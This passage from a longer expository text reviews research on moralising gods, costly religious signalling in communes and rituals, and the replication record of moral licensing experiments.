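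Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the *Nature* article in response but kept its conclusion. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues corrected the coding, expanded the database and tested causation more directly. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before Big Gods, and that the gods did not contribute to later increases. In a companion paper, Peter Turchin and other team members proposed that war between societies had driven both the growth of states and the spread of moralising religion. If so, war would explain why these gods and large societies occur together, even though neither caused the other.

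The new analysis addresses the criticism that the original data were badly coded, and it is better evidence than the original. But its larger database still depends on what people wrote down, and small societies without writing left the least evidence of what they believed.

### Gods who dislike theft in small societies

People in small societies today can be asked about their gods directly. *The Moralization Bias of Gods’ Minds*, by Purzycki, Willard and colleagues, used interviews with the 2,228 people who had played the money games in 15 communities. They were asked how important it was to each god or spirit to punish theft, murder and deceit. Punishing these acts was rated at least somewhat important in 87% of answers about the moralising gods, and even in 55% of those about the local spirits.

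The local figures ranged from 21% for a forest spirit among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea to 92% for the spirit-masters of Tyva in Siberia. Among the Hadza hunter-gatherers, they were 48% for Haine and 37% for Ishoko. Purzycki and colleagues conclude that both Hadza gods take an interest in morality, and they found no sign that direct contact with missionaries explained this.

They think the reason is how people understand minds. We expect other people to care about right and wrong, so when we imagine a spirit with a mind, we expect the same of it. That would make moral gods easy to invent in a society of any size.

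The interviews may exaggerate how much these spirits matter, though. When Tyvans list what their spirits care about, they mostly mention rituals and looking after the land. They add theft and violence when a researcher asks about them directly, so they may not think of the spirits' concern about theft when they are tempted to steal.

Still, the results cast doubt on the older counts of moralising gods. Those databases counted creator gods, so they missed spirits such as a garden spirit who punishes thieves but did not make the world. Purzycki and colleagues add that the databases often did not distinguish "absent" from "not reported", the same problem as in Seshat. The figure of under 10% for the smallest societies is therefore probably too low.

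This is a problem for both sides. If small societies commonly had moral gods, such gods did not require a population of a million. But if nearly all societies had them, they cannot explain why only some societies grew. Norenzayan and colleagues could answer that a god's reach matters more than its morals. A spirit who watches one garden may protect the yams, but merchants dealing with strangers in a distant port need a god who can see what happens there.

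The concerns people attribute to local gods seem to follow local problems. Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) looked at the concerns people listed for their gods in eight communities, and found that those of local gods reflected damaging local threats to cooperation. We would expect this pattern if the beliefs spread because they solved such problems, but also if people promoted the beliefs out of annoyance at the problems.

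### Gods as a way to control other people

Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) set out the second possibility in full in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*. Their social-control account starts from people's assumption that others would cheat less if they feared a god. Even if it is wrong, this assumption can still give people a reason to endorse the god.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 95 would repay a loan even if they didn't fear a god, but each villager thinks only 60 would. Each therefore has a reason to tell the others that a god punishes defaulters, and soon everyone hears it from everyone else. Yet the threat can change the behaviour of at most five people. A visitor who saw that the villagers feared a god and repaid their debts might easily conclude that the fear was why they repaid.

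People can have private motives for endorsing a punishing god, so doing so need not be a sacrifice for the public good. Fitouchi and colleagues describe two such motives. Some people want to extract benefits from others, as a chief does when he tells farmers that the spirits will strike anyone who withholds tribute. Others want a good reputation, which they can earn by standing up for rules that protect everybody. Endorsing a god also takes less effort and is safer than confronting a thief. The second-order free-rider problem is therefore much less severe for promoting belief in a punisher than for punishing people oneself.

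Different motives produce different religions. Where a few people can dominate the rest, the account predicts extractive religions, in which the gods demand obedience and payments. The oaths that Nigerian madams paid priests to administer worked this way on a small scale. Where people depend on each other more equally, they promote gods who punish theft and broken promises, because each person gains if the others behave. In some religions, belief itself becomes a moral duty. People who think that only fear of God keeps others honest see unbelievers as a threat, as Locke did.

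The account also has to explain why people accept a threat that is convenient for others. Part of the answer is that the idea itself is appealing, as Fitouchi and Singh described in 2022. For instance, ignoring a warning is risky, so people tend to accept it even when they are unsure it is true. Professing fear of the god also makes a person look trustworthy, which gives even a doubter a reason to profess it.

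Fitouchi and Singh note that belief in punishing gods is especially common in cultures with strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them. They see this as support for the view that people use supernatural threats to control others. But the same pattern would appear if fear of the gods made the norms strict, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The order of events also can't settle whether the social-control account is right. Belief in spirits who punish theft could come early, because villagers want to control each other too. Belief in grander gods could come later, when rulers have millions of subjects to control and subjects have millions of strangers to worry about. The account is compatible with either result from Seshat, so it is harder to refute than the Big Gods theory, but the dates give it little support.

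#### Why belief might decline

Fitouchi and colleagues make a more distinctive claim about religious decline. They argue that people endorse a punishing god for as long as they think others need one, which would explain why such religions have declined in modern societies. Suppose the suspicious village gets a reliable court, and over the years people come to think that 90 of their neighbours would repay a loan instead of 60. The threat of divine punishment no longer seems worth repeating. Parents mention it less, children grow up without much fear of it, and the village goes on repaying its debts.

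Johnson and Krüger also expect religion to fade where courts and police work well, but in their account the police replace a belief that had actually deterred cheating. The two explanations differ when crime falls but people think it is rising, because the social-control account predicts that they will keep believing in a punishing god. A country where people lost the belief while courts remained weak would provide a sharper test, since only the deterrence account requires cheating to rise there. Evidence from most rich countries cannot settle the question, because trust, courts and policing improved there together.

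### How defenders of deterrence can answer

Defenders of deterrence can accept much of this. People may promote a threat for selfish reasons because they have seen it work. Wealth boarded a plane to Europe out of fear of an oath that served only her madam, so a belief can be both a tool of control and a real deterrent. Norenzayan and colleagues themselves say that religion can legitimise inequality and let an elite exploit everyone else, especially where the group faces little outside competition. The remaining disagreement is about how much the fear changes behaviour, and the small differences in the money games do not settle it.

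Another answer concerns the few religions that came to dominate the world. Convenience might explain why people in many places invent punishing gods, but Norenzayan and colleagues think competition between groups explains why some of those gods spread much further than others. Empires brought their gods to three Seshat regions, including the Deccan, by conquest. This gives some reason to doubt the explanation, because the gods would have spread whether the armies won because of religion or because of better cavalry.

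The best reply from Norenzayan and colleagues may be that people need more than an appealing idea to believe in a punishing god. A farmer has good reason to distrust a chief who says that the gods want tribute, because the chief benefits from the claim. Fitouchi and Singh think the idea's appeal overcomes this distrust. Norenzayan and colleagues doubt it, since people enjoy stories about other nations' gods without fearing them. In their view, people come to believe in a god when they see others fast, give up sex or endure painful rituals for it, which few would do for a god they had invented to frighten others.

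## Costly requirements in communes and religious groups

Fasts and painful rituals may spread belief in a god, and they can also show a group's members whom to trust. A commune that shares its food and income attracts people who want a share without doing the work. Asking newcomers whether they are committed doesn't help, because they would all say yes. According to the signalling account, the commune can instead require something that only committed people will want to do.

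### How a cost can prove commitment

Suppose a commune requires a long fast, and membership is worth 6 to anyone who joins. The fast is a burden of 3 to a committed person and 9 to an uncommitted one. A committed person gains 3 by joining and an uncommitted person would lose 3, so only the committed join. As in the ordeal, people's choices reveal something about them.

A requirement can be too light or too heavy to separate the committed from the uncommitted. Suppose membership is worth 6 to everyone, and any fast is three times as great a burden on the uncommitted as on the committed. A short fast with a burden of 1 on the committed has a burden of 3 on the others, so everyone joins. If the burden on the committed is 7, no one joins. The fast separates the two groups only if its burden on the committed is between 2 and 6.

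The commune also has to demand more when membership becomes more valuable. If membership is worth 10, even an uncommitted person will make a sacrifice of 9 to join. The economist Eli Berman thinks something like this happened in Israel, where the government subsidized ultra-Orthodox communities and let their men defer military service. *Does It Pay To Pray* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) reports his argument that the subsidies mostly led to larger sacrifices. Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel studied in religious seminaries until age 40 on average, far longer than those elsewhere.

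A large sacrifice does not distinguish committed members from free-riders if it is equally hard for both, because either everyone will make it to join or no one will. In nature, a signal can be harder for some animals for physical reasons, as when a weak gazelle cannot leap as high as a strong one. But a free-rider is as able to fast as anyone else, so the theory has to explain why fasting would be a greater burden for him.

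### Where the difference in cost could come from

Richard Sosis suggested in *Why aren't we all hutterites* (2003) that devoted members find their rituals less of a burden than outsiders would, partly because they have performed them since childhood. He also suggested that religions may require private prayers, which cannot signal anything to other people, because they help believers convince themselves. This would make the public rituals easier to bear.

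Belief can also make up for a burden that is the same for everyone. Suppose fasting imposes a burden of 9 on everyone, and membership is still worth 6. A person with credence *c* in a god who rewards fasting with a benefit worth 12 will fast if 6 + 12*c* is more than 9, that is, if *c* is above 0.25. The threshold is the same if the god instead inflicts a harm of 12 on people who don't fast. The fast therefore separates people by how strongly they believe. It identifies good partners only if the belief also makes them cooperate, for instance because they think the same god punishes theft.

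In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations with Thaipusam Kavadi, a Tamil Hindu festival honouring the god Murugan. After ten days of fasting and prayer, devotees carry or pull decorated altars, which often weigh more than 50 kilograms, in a procession that lasts for hours. Many have hooks or skewers through their skin. The researchers asked 369 Tamils and Christians to imagine either taking part or, for comparison, hiking with a heavy backpack.

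| Estimate for Kavadi | Tamils | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Would hurt little or not at all | 77% | 41% |
| Preparation would cost over 4,000 rupees | 76% | 54% |
| Would help with money problems (most common answer) | certainly | quite likely |

Tamils expected less pain, as Sosis's explanation predicts, but they expected to spend more money. They also listed more benefits and thought the ritual more likely to cure illness, solve money problems, purify them and drive away evil spirits. The two groups gave similar estimates of the benefits of hiking. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues conclude that people take part because they believe in the ritual's benefits, and that its demands keep out anyone who expects no benefit except being trusted.

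The answers about pain may not reflect what people feel, because Tamils regard a show of pain as a sign of insincerity. One result also went against the researchers' own model, in which devotees endure more to get more from the god. Most people in both groups said that a harder ordeal would not bring greater benefits.

Christians also have other reasons to stay away, including the risk of looking out of place. The kind of free-rider described by the theory is more likely to be a Tamil who doubts the god but wants his neighbours' trust. Comparing devout and doubting Tamils would therefore be a better test.

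### Strict rules that make outside life less attractive

The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered a different reason for strict rules in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992). He treated religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's participation, and argued that even perfectly rational members could gain from strange restrictions. Carvalho, in *Religious Identity*, distinguishes two effects in his model. Strict rules screen out people who would not cooperate, and they lead members to shift effort from outside activities to the group.

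The second effect occurs even if all members are alike. Suppose an hour spent outside the church is worth 3 to Ruth. An hour in church is worth 2 to her and another 2 to the rest of the congregation, who enjoy a fuller choir and better company. She spends the hour outside, although an hour in church would produce 4 in total. Now the church bans alcohol and prescribes odd clothes, which reduces the value of an hour outside to 1.5. Ruth goes to church instead. If everyone does the same, each member gets 2 from their own hour and 2 from other people's, for a total of 4 instead of 3, even though the rule only reduced the value of time outside.

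The dress rule can work even if nobody can tell from Ruth's clothes how committed she is, and even if she doesn't fear God's punishment. The screening and signaling theories also make different predictions about members. Ruffle and Sosis point out that screening explains who joins but not why some members cooperate more than others. If rituals are signals, the members who perform them most often should also be the most cooperative.

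Iannaccone compared American churches using surveys from 1986 to 1990. Members of stricter churches attended more often, gave more money and prayed more, even after he accounted for differences such as age and income. But people who already want to spend a lot of time in church may choose a strict one, and the figures are self-reported.

Iannaccone and other economists later looked for both effects in a laboratory game, to rule out indoctrination and unusual tastes as explanations. Their 2013 account for Oxford University Press describes the experiment as "completely devoid of ideologies". Players could choose to join groups in which the money they kept for themselves earned a lower return. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups. The lower return also gave those who joined more reason to contribute.

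### Nineteenth-century American communes

Hundreds of Americans founded communes in the nineteenth century, some to live by their religion and others by socialist principles. Religious communes generally lasted longer. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes operating between 1776 and 1900, in which 63% of the religious communes and 17% of the secular ones survived ten years. If communes failed at a steady rate, about one in six secular communes closed each year, compared with one in 22 religious ones.

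In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) asked whether costly requirements could explain why religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. They searched historical documents and earlier studies for the rules of 83 communes and counted how many of 22 kinds of requirement each one imposed. These included bans on coffee, tobacco, meat or jewellery, and duties such as fasting, wearing certain clothes or handing over one's property. Religious communes had more than twice as many requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

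The signalling account does not obviously predict that costly requirements would work differently in religious and secular communes. If giving up meat proves commitment, it should do so in a socialist commune too. One explanation is that belief made the requirements bearable. A socialist who gives up his property expects a better life in return, and he can see whether he is getting it. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of religious communes expect their main reward after death, so disappointment in this life gives them less reason to leave. Religious doctrine also gave leaders an authority that secular leaders lacked.

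Sosis and Ruffle (2004), in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, add that performing sacred rituals strengthens people's commitment to the ideas behind them. A ban on tobacco to save money might not have this effect. On this view, ritual both reveals commitment and produces some of it.

The data may have more mundane explanations. Secular communes had few requirements, so they may have varied too little to show an effect. A simple count also treats giving up coffee as equal to giving up all one's property. And a commune may have many rules because it lasted a long time. If every commune adds one rule every five years, a commune that lasts 40 years will end up with eight and one that closes after five years will have one, even if the rules have no effect on survival. Most secular communes would have closed too early to show this pattern. Long-lived communes also had more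 time to leave records of their rules.

Later studies of communes are inconclusive. *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, by Bader and colleagues, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after adjusting for other differences. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. The study also included joining fees, shared income and a rural location, which should deter free-riders, but it reports none of them as significant.

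The result from Bader and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that religion helps communes survive. If religion helps a commune to grow, buy land and reach its twentieth year, adjusting for size, ownership and age removes much of that effect. The sample came from a voluntary directory that left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group whose members share their property, so it missed some of the most demanding communities in the country. The researchers also could not trace every commune, and some of the missing ones may have closed.

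*The Success of American Communes*, another statistical study, supports the view that commitment helped communes last. But it also found that communes did better if they made some concessions to members' self-interest. That fits the simple model, in which too heavy a requirement drives away even committed people.

### Prayer on the kibbutz

An Israeli kibbutz is a commune in which, traditionally, a surgeon and a dishwasher receive the same income and the community pays for everyone's food, electricity and transport. Most kibbutzim are firmly secular, but 16 belong to modern Orthodox Jews. Ruffle and Sosis used this difference to test whether ritual is linked to cooperation.

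Experimenters paired members of the same kibbutz without telling them who their partner was. Each pair shared an envelope of 100 shekels, and each partner privately decided how much to take. If they asked for more than 100 in total, neither got anything. Otherwise the experimenters increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally between them. Taking one more shekel reduces each partner's share of the remainder by 0.75 shekels, so the player who takes it gains 0.25 and his partner loses 0.75. The game resembles kibbutz life, where a person who leaves the heating on enjoys all the warmth and pays only a small part of the bill.

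Religious men took less than religious women. Signalling theory predicts this difference because Orthodox Judaism expects men, but not women, to pray together three times a day. The men who went to synagogue daily were the most cooperative. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women.

This comparison is useful because the men and women of a religious kibbutz presumably believe in much the same God. If fear of God alone explained cooperation, they should cooperate to a similar degree. But men who worship daily may believe more strongly than other men, or be more dutiful. Ruffle and Sosis leave open whether prayer makes people cooperative or cooperative people pray more.

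The partners were also anonymous, so no player could use the other's synagogue attendance to decide how far to trust him. The experiment therefore shows that attendance would have helped players judge whom to trust, but not that people use it this way. Ruffle and Sosis give a possible example of such trust among ultra-Orthodox diamond dealers in New York, who seal deals worth millions of dollars with a handshake. The dealers may trust each other because of their strict religious life, but a dealer who cheated would also lose his place in a close community, and that ordinary punishment could explain the trust too.

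### Pain and generosity in Mauritius

*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), by the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues, reports a study of giving at the Kavadi festival. The researchers offered people ten 20-rupee coins, roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker, to answer questions about the festival, then asked each person for an anonymous donation. According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, people who had performed the painful ritual gave more than twice as much as those who had taken part in a milder one. Among the performers, those who reported more pain gave more.

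People were not randomly assigned to the painful ritual at the festival, so the most devoted Hindus may have chosen both to suffer more and to give more. That would fit the signalling account, since a signal only has to identify generous people, not make them generous.

Xygalatas reports that the link between pain and giving extended to friends and relatives who watched but were not pierced. Their giving is harder to explain, because they had endured nothing that could prove their commitment. The shared emotion may have made them generous, or devoted people may have devoted families.

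Regular worship can be better evidence of good character than a spectacular sacrifice. In two villages in South India, the anthropologist Eleanor Power found that regular worship predicted a reputation for trustworthiness better than occasional dramatic acts did, because neighbours sometimes took the dramatic acts for showing off. Going to the temple every week for 20 years may be harder than enduring one painful afternoon, and a person who only wants to impress others has less reason to keep that up.

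### Paying to join without a god

Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) recruited 372 Czech students from a largely secular pool to test whether signalling can work without religion (*Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*). They first asked the students how much each would put into a common pot for every amount the others might contribute. They used the answers to class the students as cooperators, selfish players or "tempted" players, who cooperated until free-riding became too profitable.

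About a week later, 284 of the students played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with 40 crowns each per round. Beforehand they had chosen between two kinds of group. Both asked members to contribute as much as possible, but one also destroyed part of each member's money before every round, as a sign of good intentions. This sacrifice was 6 crowns a round for some students and 1 for others.

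| | Sacrifice of 6 crowns | Sacrifice of 1 crown |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who chose the costly group | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted players who chose it | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish players who chose it | 32% | 61% |
| Chance of contributing nothing, costly group | 6% | 8% |
| Chance of contributing nothing, free group | 25% | 16% |

The larger sacrifice screened out selfish players fairly well. Those rates imply that about one member in six of the 6-crown group was selfish, compared with one in three in the group that was free to join. Members of the 6-crown group also contributed a larger share of the money they had left. But they earned no more than players who had sacrificed nothing, because the sacrifice offset the gains from cooperation. The group that gave up only 1 crown earned the most.

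Selfish players joined the 1-crown group almost as readily as cooperators did, so sorting is unlikely to explain all of the group's success. Paying even one crown may have reassured players that the others meant to contribute.

Another surprise is that the larger sacrifice put off so many selfish players. If one of them joins the 6-crown group and keeps his remaining 34 crowns while the other three contribute all of theirs, he ends the round with 85. In a free group whose other members contribute half their money, the same behaviour earns him 70. He therefore does better in the costly group unless the others notice the cheating and stop contributing. Lang and colleagues accordingly suggest that a signal of this kind works best when people meet repeatedly, because a cheat may not have time to recover what he paid to get in. The signal's reliability thus depends partly on how the other members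 react.

Signalling can work without a believed punisher, at least when the cost is a few crowns and the game lasts five rounds. In secular kibbutzim, people accept a much larger cost without one. A surgeon who accepts a dishwasher's income gives up a great deal, and someone who cares mainly about money would find that harder than a convinced socialist would. Ruffle and Sosis report that members of secular kibbutzim, who had no rituals, cooperated more than city residents did in the same game. But many kibbutzim fell into debt in the 1980s, and some then began charging households for things that had been free. Members of secular kibbutzim had no promised afterlife to make up for the shrinking economic benefits of membership.

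Belief therefore seems to matter most when a requirement is demanding and lasts for years, but it need not be belief in a punisher. When Tamils listed the benefits of the Kavadi ritual, they most often mentioned feeling close to God and becoming pure. Belief in a god who only rewards can persuade people to undergo a demanding ritual, even if fear of a punishing god is what stops them from stealing.

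### How sacrifice makes belief spread

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich described another effect of costly acts, which may explain where the belief comes from. Suppose a stranger tells you that a blue mushroom is safe to eat. He may be lying, but if he eats one himself, you have good reason to think he believes it. Henrich uses the term "credibility-enhancing display" for an act like this, which would be costly to someone who did not hold the belief he professes.

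A display of this kind differs from a signal in what observers learn from it. Commune members watch a newcomer fast to judge whether he will do his share of the work, whereas a child who watches her mother fast learns that her mother really believes in God, and becomes more likely to believe too. The mother may not be trying to prove anything. She may not even see the fast as a loss overall, if she thinks God will repay her, just as a man who is right that the mushroom is safe loses nothing by eating it.

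Displays could also explain why religions make demands on people who never chose to join. The rules of a Hutterite colony cannot have screened a child who was born there, but she has grown up among adults who live by those rules every day. In surveys, people are more likely to remain religious as adults if their parents attended services, fasted and gave money to their congregation. Devout parents probably also talk about God more and choose more religious schools, so the surveys can't show how much of the effect comes from the displays.

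A costly display shows only that someone is sincere, and a sincere person may be wrong that a mushroom is safe to eat or that a god exists. The display is also weaker evidence of sincerity if the observer can see another motive for it. In the Hindu ritual of Kavadi, high-status people walk at the front of the procession and often choose a less painful form of the ritual, so a child could reasonably conclude that they are there to be seen.

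If Henrich is right, the deterrence and signalling accounts depend on each other. Belief helps people bear demanding rituals, and the rituals persuade the next generation to believe. Suppose a congregation drops its fasts. The parents still fear God and repay their debts, but their children learn about God from people who no longer give up anything for him, and may grow up believing too weakly to fear his punishment.

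## Moral credentials and the loosening of restraint

A costly sacrifice can persuade others that someone is trustworthy. Once they trust him, he has less to fear from their suspicion, so he may behave less carefully. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for behaving worse after behaving well. The best-known experiments on it concern hiring decisions.

### How a good record excuses a doubtful act

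Suppose Karen thinks there is a 20% chance that Tom, a manager she does business with, is sexist. Tom then says that a sales job on building sites would suit a man better. If a sexist manager is twice as likely to say this as a fair-minded one, Karen's suspicion should rise to 33%. But suppose she knows that Tom once hired a woman in a close contest, which 90% of fair-minded managers but only 50% of sexist ones would have done. The same remark now leaves her suspicion at 22%. If Karen drops anyone she thinks more than 30% likely to be sexist, the earlier hire lets Tom make the remark without losing her business.

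Tom's earlier choice is a moral credential, a past good act that makes a later doubtful act look innocent. It gives much less protection if the later act is blatant. If a sexist manager were 100 times as likely as other managers to make the remark, Karen's suspicion would be 93% with the credential and 96% without it. The credential should also give little protection if the good act was easy. If the woman was so clearly the best applicant that 80% of sexist managers would have hired her too, the original remark raises Karen's suspicion to 31%, and Tom loses her business.

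Credentials can also affect how a person sees himself. If Tom wants to think of himself as fair, remembering the woman he hired may let him prefer a man this time without doubting his fairness.

A moral credit offsets a bad act, whereas a moral credential makes the act look less bad. A man who has given to charity may feel good enough about himself to pad his expenses, even though he knows this is cheating. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, sets out what each theory predicts. Credentials should work only when the two acts are of the same kind and the second is open to interpretation. A record of hiring women, for example, does not make theft look innocent. Credits can offset a different kind of wrong, even a blatant one. Neither theory predicts licensing when someone blatantly breaks the very rule he has just upheld, because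 he then looks like a hypocrite.

### Monin and Miller's experiments

In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) tested the idea on students at Princeton University. In the first experiment, some students judged whether five statements were right or wrong, including "Most women are not really smart". Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. The first group rejected 4.2 of the five on average, and the second group 2.5. A third group saw no statements.

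All 200 students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders. They rated whether the job would suit a woman or a man better, on a scale from 1 (much better for a woman) to 7 (much better for a man), with 4 as neutral.

In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The strongest applicant, who had the best grades and a degree from a prestigious university, was a white woman or a black man for some students and a white man for others. The other four were always white men. More than 83% of the students chose the strongest applicant. The students then rated either the cement job or a post in a police force whose officers told racist jokes. Both descriptions gave them a respectable reason to prefer a white man, such as the hostility that anyone else would face.

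The third experiment, with 30 students, tested whether the credential worked through other people's opinions of the students or through the students' opinions of themselves. Some students answered both questions for the same experimenter. For others, a second experimenter came in after the first task and handed out the police question, so these students believed he did not know whom they had chosen.

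| Experiment | First task | Average rating of the second job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (men only) | Statements about "most women" | 5.1 |
| | Statements about "some women" | 4.4 |
| | No statements | 4.6 |
| 2 | Star applicant was a woman or a black man | 4.8 |
| | Star applicant was a white man | 4.4 |
| 3 | Star was black, same experimenter | 4.9 |
| | Star was black, new experimenter | 4.8 |
| | Star was white | 4.2 |

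In each experiment, students with a credential leaned further towards a man or a white person, except for women in the first experiment, who gave ratings of 4.3 or 4.4 whatever they had read. Monin and Miller suspect that the statements about "most women" insulted these women.

Two other explanations fit the results less well. Reading sexist statements might have made men more sexist, but 39 men who rated only how ambiguous the statements were showed no such effect. Students might also have wanted to balance their choices, but those who first chose a white man did not then favour a woman or a black man.

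Choosing the star applicant was a poor credential, because a prejudiced person who wanted the best employee would have chosen the same one. Monin and Miller compare it to tokenism, in which an organisation points to its few minority employees as proof of fairness. If the students saw their choice as evidence that they were unprejudiced, they greatly overrated it.

The psychologist Ethan Meyers raised a more basic objection in *Revisiting moral licensing*, a review published with Chambers (2023). A credential is supposed to change how people interpret a doubtful act, but Monin and Miller measured only how willing students were to state a preference. Krumm and Corning (2008) studied observers, and found that they are generally less likely to see prejudice in someone who displays credentials.

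Monin and Miller took the third experiment as evidence that credentials work at least partly by improving self-image, since the new experimenter knew nothing of the student's good record. But each group had only about ten people. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.7 points, as large as the whole effect. Switching experimenters may therefore have made no difference or removed nearly all of the effect.

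### Smaller effects in larger studies

Researchers usually report the size of the moral licensing effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Blanken and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a *d* of 0.31. At that size, a person who has just done something good will behave worse than a random member of the comparison group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

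Those studies had 81 participants on average. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect an effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. If researchers publish only the studies that detect an effect, the average published effect will be too high.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for publication bias in a slightly larger collection of studies. One method uses how the effect shrinks as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05, or no licensing. The other estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

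Many laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's experiment on 3,134 people, using the sexist statements. They found licensing, but with a *d* of 0.15 instead of the original 0.87.

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken and colleagues, 2014) reports three repeats of a related 2009 experiment, in which people who wrote a story about themselves using words such as "generous" then pledged less to charity. Blanken and colleagues tested 105 Dutch students, then another 150, and 940 Americans, and found no licensing in any of the three samples. Combining their results with the originals gave a *d* of 0.07, not clearly different from zero. The task may partly explain the result, because around half of the participants did not write about themselves or used the words to deny having the trait.

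In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. The effect was close to zero for race (0.02 to 0.08) and reversed for gender (−0.38 to −0.50). People who had been able to choose a woman were less inclined to say that the cement job suited a man. They also found no evidence that a credential works better when both choices concern the same trait, whether race or gender, than when one concerns each.

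These replications may have happened to pick the weakest experiments. To avoid that problem, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many people. About three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the new data, two showed licensing, five showed the opposite, and 18 showed no clear effect.

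Ferguson and colleagues combined the largest set of studies, with 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, remembered or imagined something good. The average licensing effect was 0.04. The effect was 0.25 when the second act was a bad deed, such as cheating, but licensing did not appear when the second act was a failure to do good, such as giving less to charity. Both corrections for missing studies reduced the 0.25 to about zero.

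Neither credentials nor credits explained the pattern. Ferguson and colleagues first assumed that failing to do good is more open to interpretation than doing harm. If so, the studies where credentials should have worked showed slightly better behaviour after a good act (−0.16), and licensing appeared in the studies where people should have worried about hypocrisy. But this assumption classed the hiring questions as blatant wrongs, although Monin and Miller had designed them to be ambiguous. When Ferguson and colleagues instead asked whether people had a plausible innocent excuse, they found no clear effect for either theory.

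In a second analysis, Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results from people who had first done something bad. These people later did more good than others did, with an effect size of 0.27. The evidence that people make up for bad acts therefore seems somewhat better than the evidence that they treat good acts as license to behave worse.

### Does someone have to be watching?

Many of the failed replications came from online experiments, including Rotella and Barclay's *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. If people misbehave after a good act because their reputation is now safe, an online study may miss the effect, since participants alone at a screen have no reputation to protect.

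Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, tested this by combining 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders sorted the experiments by how closely participants were watched. Participants counted as unobserved if they were online or alone in a laboratory, as partly observed if they shared a room with others, and as fully observed if they answered directly to an experimenter or knew someone would see their answers. The researchers then corrected for missing studies by averaging 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about those studies.

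| Observation | Licensing effect | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partial | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Full | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 means that a person with a good record behaves worse than a random member of the comparison group about 64% of the time. When nobody was watching, the corrected figure is 50%, the same as chance.

Rotella and colleagues conclude that reputation drives licensing. They suggest that earning a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so people who have already impressed an observer can relax a little. If licensing came only from self-image, it should be just as strong in private. They do not rule out a role for self-image, since few of the experiments prompted people to think about what kind of person they were.

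The result for full observation comes from only 11 comparisons with 546 people. After correction, the plausible range for the effect runs from 0 to 0.79. The data are about nine times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not, but one of six checks with different starting assumptions gave slight evidence against it. The evidence that licensing disappears in private is also uncertain. The abstract gives odds of about nine to one against an effect among unobserved people, while the results section gives about three to one.

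The experiments being compared may also differ in more than observation. Unobserved people showed more licensing in laboratories and other face-to-face settings (0.25) than online (0.06), before any correction. Rotella and colleagues think that even an unobserved person feels more watched in a laboratory. Laboratory studies may also have had stronger tasks or more unpublished failures. When the researchers analyzed observation, location and publication together, full observation still predicted more licensing, but location did not.

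Other evidence on audiences is mixed. On the reputation account, an observer who does not know about the good act should not excuse the bad one. Ferguson and colleagues compared studies in which the same audience appeared to see both acts with studies that used two audiences. The effect was 0.04 with the same audience and −0.09 with two, a difference in the expected direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. They also cite an experiment by Greene and Low in which licensing appeared only when people believed their second act was private, which is hard to explain by reputation. Settling the matter would require randomly assigning people to the same observer, a new observer or none. Monin and Miller's third experiment came closest to this design, but it had only 30 participants.

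Even pictures of eyes may discourage littering and theft. Findings that observation makes people behave worse may be compatible with this, because a good reputation may simply remove part of the restraint that the observer created. Suppose people give 3 coins out of 10 when alone and 5 when a stranger watches. Someone who has already shown the stranger how generous he is might give 4. This counts as licensing because he gives less than other people who are being watched, but he still gives more than he would alone. Rotella and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since they compared people with good records only with others in the same experiment.

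### When one good act leads to another

Older research found that good acts make further good acts more likely, an effect psychologists call moral consistency. In a typical experiment, the researcher makes a small request and then a much larger one, which salespeople know as the foot-in-the-door technique. In a classic 1966 study, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Ferguson and colleagues found an effect of −0.44 in studies that used the technique for good causes, where the minus sign means better behaviour. This effect is larger than their estimate for licensing and held up better under correction.

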